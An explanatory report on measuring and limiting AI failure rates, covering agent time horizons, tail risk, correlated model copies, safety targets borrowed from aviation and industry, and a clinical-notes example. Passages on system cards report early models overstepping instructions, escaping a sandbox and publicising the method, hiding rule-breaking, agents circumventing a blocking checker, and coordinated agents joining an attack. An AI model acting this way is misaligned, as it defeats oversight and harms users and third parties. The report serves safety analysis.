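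A falling failure rate can increase exposure to failures, because people give more work to a system they trust. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic says that the model's reliability led its staff to use it broadly, often with more access and less supervision than they gave earlier models. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that card, lists failure rates on a simulated test of destructive actions: 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. At these rates, a company that gave Mythos Preview ten times as many such tasks as Opus 4.6 would see about the same number of failures.

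### Long tasks

When a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, each extra step in a task also gives it another chance to fail. If each step fails independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the task, the chance of failing a task of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for claims in a response.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
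|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of failing a 1,000-step task. To complete such tasks 99% of the time, it would need to fail no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

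number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step task about as often. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially. The formula also shows why a floor matters more for agents. If the failure rate per step levelled off at 0.1%, 693 steps would remain the longest task a model could complete about half the time, and 10 steps the longest it could complete 99% of the time.

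### Half-lives and time horizons

Steps are hard to define in real work, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple link between the two. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon T₅₀ is the half-life:

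chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any other success rate s, the time horizon is:

Tₛ = T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

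The constant-hazard prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes and whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. It was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

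One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the half-life is 20 minutes for 30% of tasks and ten hours for the other 70%.

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks (30%) | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Other tasks (70%) | 3 hours 13 minutes | 10 hours |
| All tasks together | 26 minutes | 4 hours 51 minutes |

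The bottom row almost matches the figures for Opus 4.5. On tasks of about 27 minutes, this invented model succeeds 80% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time on hard tasks and 97% on the rest. The average would overstate the success rate for anyone who works mostly on hard tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 performed unevenly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

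The ratio of the two horizons is weaker evidence, because it depends on the curve that METR fits to the results. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it was credited with more successes than before.

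Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.5 would give a 50% horizon of 3 hours 8 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to the constant-hazard prediction. The two extremes need not occur together, but they show that the choice of curve could account for much of the gap. The error bars are also wide. In a January note from METR (2026), the writer reports having no idea whether the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

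Researchers also disagree about whether the hazard changes during a task. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew his earlier hypothesis after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that a declining hazard fitted every model better. But a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard is constant within each task. In the example above, the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the remaining tasks are mostly easier ones and the overall hazard declines. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

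Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however much data goes into them. Running the same task more than once can help. If the hazard is constant within each task, and difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length, a model should be as likely to succeed twice at a task of one length as once at a task twice as long. Zhao estimates that, for the leading models, two successes were typically as likely as one success at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests either that the hazard rises during a task or that difficulty for the model grows faster than human working time. The result is tentative, because it was no longer statistically clear in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

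The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves which fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

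### Repaired and repeated mistakes

Agents can lower their risk of failing a long task by noticing and fixing their mistakes. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, an error rate of 0.1% per step becomes a failure rate of 0.01%, and the chance of failing a 1,000-step task drops from 63% to 9.5%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, gives some evidence that agents are getting better at this. The researchers reviewed roughly 60 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and a newer model, and found the newer model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. But an agent can't take back an email or restore a database that has no backup, so some of the most damaging errors can't be repaired.

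Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only 5–10% of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one after another, depend heavily on distant parts of the context, and that the rest become almost certain. They therefore use one error rate for the k key tokens and a much lower one for the other n − k:

chance of no error = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

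The same reasoning applies to the steps within a task. Suppose a 1,000-step task has 20 hard steps, which each fail 2% of the time, and 980 easy ones, which each fail 0.001% of the time. The chance that the task fails is 34%, about the same as if every step had the average failure rate. If the task grows to 2,000 steps but still has only 20 hard ones, the chance rises only to 35%, whereas applying the original average rate to every step would give 56%. How much the risk of failure grows with task length therefore depends mainly on whether longer tasks contain more hard steps.

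Other evidence suggests that one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would take 69 turns to reach the same chance.

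To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to vary how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was entirely correct, so length alone explained part of the decline. Larger models were no less prone to the effect of earlier errors, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

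Reasoning models can still fail when a task gets longer without getting harder. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count how often certain words appeared in a paragraph. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% or more with up to six words and short paragraphs, but below 40% with much longer paragraphs. Newer models can surely handle longer paragraphs, but the accumulation of small errors that Malek and colleagues describe would still matter once the paragraphs were long enough.

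The formula for independent steps can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often long tasks fail, because some errors are repaired and others lead to more errors. Measuring success on whole tasks of the intended length avoids having to guess which effect is stronger.

### Losses with the same average

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. Suppose 1% of a system's responses cost the user $10 each, and 0.001% cost $1 million each. Per response, the common failures cost 10 cents on average and the rare ones cost $10, so the rare ones cause 99% of the expected loss. Fixing half of the common failures would almost halve the failure rate but reduce the expected loss by only 0.5%.

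Even the expected loss doesn't show how severe the tail is, meaning the rare and worst outcomes. A 1% chance of losing $100 and a 0.001% chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $1, but most people could absorb a $100 loss, while losing $100,000 could ruin them.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases. The analyst first chooses what share of cases to look at, such as the worst 5%, and calls it q. For a single possible loss of size L with probability p, the conditional value at risk is:

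L × p/q if q is larger than p, and L otherwise

| Cases included | 1% chance of losing $100 | 0.001% chance of losing $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All (the mean) | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 5% | $20 | $20 |
| Worst 1% | $100 | $100 |
| Worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Worst 0.001% | $100 | $100,000 |

Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction q of cases, is the same for the two risks unless q is below 1%. At larger values of q, both averages include every loss, and the losses have the same total. The measure is therefore useful only if q is small enough to isolate the outcomes that matter. It also requires a numerical value for the harm from each failure, which is hard to agree on for a leaked medical record or a death.

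Tests can easily miss the second risk. In 10,000 trials, the $100 loss would occur about 100 times, but the $100,000 loss would have a 90% chance of never occurring.

### Better aligned but riskier

A model can fail less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin", but believes it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger by taking them on harder climbs.

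Anthropic gives three reasons why rare failures can matter more than the average. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. Its methods are often less intuitive, so people find them harder to check. Users also have an incentive to give it more autonomy and supervise it less.

The card gives examples of rare but severe failures. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all users' similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In a test, another early version was asked to escape from a restricted computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents across all of its internal use.

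Anthropic's tests had not shown how severe such failures could be. The company says it didn't know the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally, partly because its automated audit was poor at imitating long sessions on computers with network access. Every version seemed safer than Opus 4.6 in tests that isolated the model's own decisions, so an evaluator who looked only at those results would have expected less harm.

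Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Risk can rise even when a model fails less often. The failure rate on the test of destructive actions fell by a factor of about ten between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but if use tripled and the average damage per failure quadrupled, the expected harm would still rise by about 17%. Those two multipliers are invented, and Anthropic's statement about risk is a judgment rather than a measurement. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved.

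### Copies that fail together

People usually make mistakes alone, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 12 a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the worst 1% of days will average about 22 failures. If a shared cause makes all the agents fail together, there will be no failures on 99% of days and 1,200 on the other 1%.

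Correlation also weakens the protection that a second copy provides. Suppose one copy checks another's work, each misses a certain kind of problem with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each copy of a model misses a problem 1% of the time, two independent copies would both miss it 0.01% of the time. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss it about 0.5% of the time, or about fifty times as often.

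In METR's data, a model's runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A server fault could produce matching results by affecting several runs at once, so Zhao checked whether runs that METR started at about the same time matched more often than runs it started at different times. They didn't match noticeably more often, which suggests that the matching results came from the model and the task, though the check would usually miss a modest effect.

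A checker from another developer may miss the same errors. Two Claude models and a Gemini model accepted nearly all of Yang and Wang's impossible steel beams, so they would have been poor checks on one another.

Agents that communicate can also spread a failure. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which had been exchanging messages, joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If the agents had failed independently, that many could plausibly have joined only if each was more likely than not to do so.

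### When the mean is enough

The mean loss is the right measure when failures are numerous and mostly independent, and whoever bears the losses can easily absorb them. Suppose a shop's chatbot sends a million replies a year and 1% of them lead to a $100 refund. The expected cost is $1 million, and the actual total would typically differ from that by only about $10,000. The shop can budget for the mean and choose whichever chatbot has the lowest expected cost.

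If 0.001% of the replies cost $100,000 each instead, the expected total is still $1 million, but it comes from about ten losses, and the actual total would typically differ from it by more than $300,000. With a billion replies, the variation would again be only about 1% of the total. A very large company could therefore treat the two risks alike if the losses were independent and it paid for all of them.

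Averaging over more replies doesn't help if a single fault can affect all of them at once. It also doesn't help a customer who bears a $100,000 loss alone, or anyone harmed in a way that money can't repair. In those cases, severe failures need a limit separate from the one on the average.

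## Setting the failure rate a use can tolerate

A limit on severe failures has to be set for each use, since one hospital might use a model to write newsletters and another might use the same model to write medical notes. Setting the limit means deciding how much harm would be tolerable, then working backwards to a failure rate.

### Working backwards from harm

1. List the ways in which a failure could hurt someone, including people who never use the system.
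2. Separate the harms that someone can undo, such as a wrong appointment date, from those that nobody can, such as a death or a leaked medical record.
3. Estimate the exposure, N, as the number of opportunities to fail each year.
4. For each kind of harm, choose a tolerable number of cases per year, T.
5. Estimate c, the share of failures that checks will catch, and h, the share of uncaught failures that will cause this harm.
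6. Calculate the failure rate required of the model for each kind of harm, and use the lowest.

The formula for the last step is:

required failure rate = T / (N × h × (1 − c))

The result is very sensitive to c. Raising c from 90% to 99% lets the model fail ten times as often for the same amount of harm. If a planner assumes 90% and the true figure is 80%, the harm will be twice what was planned.

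### Targets in aviation and industry

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets stricter limits for more severe failures.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
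| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which left the systems a budget of one per 10 million hours. Checking that all the dangerous failures together stayed within this budget was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

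10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The one-in-a-billion figure therefore rests on a rough accident rate and two round-number assumptions. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but doesn't treat it as sufficient. The FAA also generally requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can lead to a catastrophe. And it doesn't accept a calculated rate below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

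IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for the equipment that protects people when something else goes wrong. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
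| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a boiler overheats once a year and its owner would tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 overheats, a rate within SIL 3.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its inspectors, says that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra check would cost £100,000 a year and prevent harm valued at £40,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP could still require it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn,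 mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefits when the risk is close to intolerable. If the risk is intolerable, the employer has to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

### What carries over to language models

The severity scale carries over easily, and so does dividing the tolerable failure rate among the ways a system can fail. If a hospital would tolerate one death in ten years from an AI tool, and its staff can think of ten ways the tool could cause a death, an equal split allows each way one death in 100 years.

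The rule against single failures also applies to language models. In its guidance on control systems, HSE doesn't accept a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a system that wasn't designed for safety. A general-purpose chatbot is such a system, so it shouldn't be the only protection against a death.

Aviation's lowest failure rates come from multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. If two such parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for a language model, which has no separate parts with known failure rates and whose mistakes are more like design errors than failures from wear. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA deals with design errors by asking for a more rigorous development process, which includes checking that the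 requirements are complete and correct. A system that answers any question in English can't pass that check, because nobody can write complete requirements for it.

### A clinical summarising tool

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to write 100,000 consultation notes a year, and a doctor who reviews every note catches 90% of the errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report error rates for such a tool in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 primary care consultations. Two clinicians compared each of the 450 notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

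Fabrications appeared in 1.47% of sentences. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about 0.42 fabrications per note, of which 0.19 were major. Important omissions were much more common.

| | In 450 notes | Per note | In 100,000 notes | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major fabrications | 84 | 0.19 | 18,700 | 1,870 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.64 | 63,600 | 6,360 |
| All major errors | 370 | 0.82 | 82,200 | 8,220 |

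To judge whether about 8,220 uncaught errors would be tolerable, the hospital has to decide how much harm it will accept. The limits on harm and the shares of errors that cause it are invented for this example.

| | Harm that doctors can put right | Permanent harm or death |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable cases per year | 20 | 0.1 (one in ten years) |
| Share of uncaught major errors that cause it | 1% | 0.02% |
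| Tolerable uncaught errors per year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Tolerable errors per year before review | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Tolerable errors per note before review | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Permanent harm, the rarer kind, sets the target at one major error in 20 notes. The measured rate is 16 times the target and would cause about 82 reversible harms and 1.6 permanent ones a year. One improved prompt produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions in 25 notes, which is still nine times the target. The sample is also so small that one note in 25 with a major fabrication is compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 20% of notes.

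The hospital could reduce the harm from a given failure rate without waiting for a better model. It could use the tool only for routine visits, or have ordinary software copy allergies and drug doses from the patient's record so that the model never writes them.

Other tools may have higher error rates. Asgari and colleagues work at the company Tortus AI and tested their own note-writing system. Published fabrication rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, and this example uses the lowest.

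The share of errors that cause harm is even less certain. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed risks to patients. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. That supports using a small share, but an average over 100 visits provides little evidence about an outcome as rare as one error in 5,000.

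### When errors become too rare to notice

A 90% catch rate has some support from industry. HSE assumes in its guidance that a human operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, or one in 100 at best. But those operators usually have an alarm to alert them to a problem. A doctor reading a note has no such signal, and has to remember something that isn't on the page to notice an omission. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors.

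The share of the model's errors that people catch may also fall as the model improves. People tend to monitor a machine less carefully once it has proved reliable, which psychologists call "automation complacency". Psychologists have also found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in luggage, are more likely to miss it when it is rare.

Some clinicians may be checking too little. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a summarising tool at seven hospitals. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of the statements in the tool's summaries as fabricated, yet 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That share is alarmingly high for a hospital that is counting on careful review, although Yesil Science interprets it as a lack of trust. The survey measured attitudes, so it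 doesn't show how many errors the clinicians would miss.

The table below repeats the clinical example with a falling catch rate. Each time the error rate halves, the share of errors the reviewer misses rises by half. This relationship is an assumption made for illustration and is not based on measurements.

| Major errors per note | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught per year if the reviewer always catches 90% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
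| Catch rate if it falls | 90% | 85% | 78% | 66% | 49% |
| Uncaught per year if it falls | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,400 | 2,500 |

The model's error rate falls sixteenfold, but the number of uncaught errors falls only about threefold. At the supposed target of 0.05 errors per note, uncaught errors are still five times the hospital's limit of 500 a year. If the pattern continued, the reviewer would be catching nothing by the time uncaught errors fell to that limit, so the model would have to meet it alone, by making no more than one major error per 200 notes.

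If the share of errors the reviewer missed instead doubled each time the model's failure rate halved, the number of uncaught errors would stay at 8,000 until the reviewer was missing every error. The harm to patients would level off despite the model's improvement.

A hospital can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in some notes, as long as it removes any that the reviewer misses before the notes enter the record. With 400 planted errors and a true catch rate of 90%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

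### Asking before acting

An agent can ask for a person's approval before it does something consequential. The GPT-6 Astra card reports OpenAI's tests of this with a confirmation policy (instructions for when the model should pause and ask, for example before making a purchase). The tests use realistic workplace software and are deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

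| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57% but Astra's by only 12%. If it had worked as well for Astra as for Sol, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 1.4%, half the measured figure. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra may already avoid most of the mistakes the policy would have prevented. A planner therefore can't measure a safeguard's effect on one model and assume the same value of c for the next.

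The policy also depends on the model detecting when it should ask. That may be why it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, since an agent that fails to identify a file as private has no reason to pause. Software that blocks every purchase or outgoing file until someone approves it would avoid this problem, but the approver would face the same difficulty as the doctor. If three in 1,000 requests are wrong, people will get used to clicking "yes". Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the number of requests down. OpenAI gives no figure for how carefully users check what they approve.

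OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can hand some of these decisions to a second model, which blocks commands it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested what agents do after a command is blocked, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. The check works only if the agent doesn't get round it. The second model also needs evidence to judge from, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

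### A second model as checker

A model can check every output without getting bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were accurate models, or if they shared a developer or underlying design. Using better models for both writing and checking could therefore reduce the errors each makes while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

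Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters when several models vote. Errors by their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges after that hardly helps. As n grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 2.9% of them at this correlation, compared with 1% if they were independent.

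Choosing a different type of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. If the cause is disagreement among the raters, some of these shared errors may not be errors.

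HSE recommends making protective systems independent by using different technology, manufacturers or software. For clinical notes, a program that compares every drug and dose with the prescribing record would be a better second check than another language model. It would catch only one type of error, but it would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

### Whether human error is the right standard

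People make mistakes too, so demanding zero failures from a model can leave patients worse off. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people have at least one error and four omissions on average. In their experiments, the model averaged 0.42 fabrications and 3.8 omissions per note before review. If these counts are comparable, a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year will have nearly 80,000 more errors and omissions for each year it waits for a perfect tool, and its doctors will keep writing notes in time they could spend with patients. No established safety standard requires zero failures. HSE says the only way to eliminate a risk entirely is to stop the activity, and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure started from the accident rate of the time.

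However, the counts may not be comparable, because they come from different studies and the human estimate covers errors of every severity. Asgari and colleagues say that their best methods reduced major errors below human rates, but showing this would require the same clinicians to grade notes by doctors and by the model without knowing who or what wrote each one. A fair trial would also compare doctors working alone with doctors reviewing the model's notes, because the hospital is choosing between these two.

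Even if the model's notes were better than doctors' on average, there would be a serious objection to using it, because a single model writes all 100,000 notes and can repeat the same mistake across them, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another. If an update caused it to reverse the statement about allergies in one note in 200, 500 patients a year would have the same dangerous error in their records, and so would patients at every other hospital using that model. The patients harmed or killed by this error might have been safe without the tool.

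Human performance is a reasonable minimum standard for errors that are independent and easy to correct. It is harder to defend as the standard for permanent harm, or for faults that could affect thousands of people at once, so in those cases a tool should also have to meet a fixed limit and have an independent check. Matching human performance isn't a reason to stop improving a tool. Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a hospital whose AI notes were already better than its doctors' would still have to add a cheap check that removed half of the remaining errors.

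## Showing by testing that a failure is rare enough

A hospital or developer that has chosen a tolerable failure rate needs evidence that the model meets it. Even a test with no failures only rules out failure rates above a certain level, which depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of:

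(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

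A language model that completes 500 runs without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If the model fails during the test, the evaluator needs more runs to support the same claim.

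| Failures seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 10.5 million | 17.0 million |

The evaluator has to choose the number of trials in advance. Someone who extends the test after every failure until the model passes will accept bad models more than 5% of the time.

A model that meets the target of one failure in a million trials can easily fail the test, which requires three million trials without a failure. A model that fails once in two million trials has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails once in ten million trials has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the target.

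### Rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

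Correcting faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program's failure rate and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing three million short answers is feasible, but three million one-hour tasks would take 1,000 copies about four months. Somebody also has to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

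In their own 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an evaluator who starts with no knowledge of the system, they derive the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without a failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. If we count conversations instead of hours, a model that has handled 10,000 conversations without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 and a 1% chance of getting through the next million.

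An evaluator who has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such reasons are usually strong enough. One possible reason is the developer's record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the evaluator knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models in a row, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance of success, or 86%, which is far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. Combining a good record with a test that finds no failures helps only modestly.

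Every correction also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the system for a long time afterwards. A language model changes much more between generations than a program does after one correction, so failure-free tests of the previous model provide little evidence that the new one rarely fails.

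A developer also can't avoid the problem by multiplying the failure rates of a model and a checker, because a feasible test can't show that the two fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if they were independent. But 100 years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

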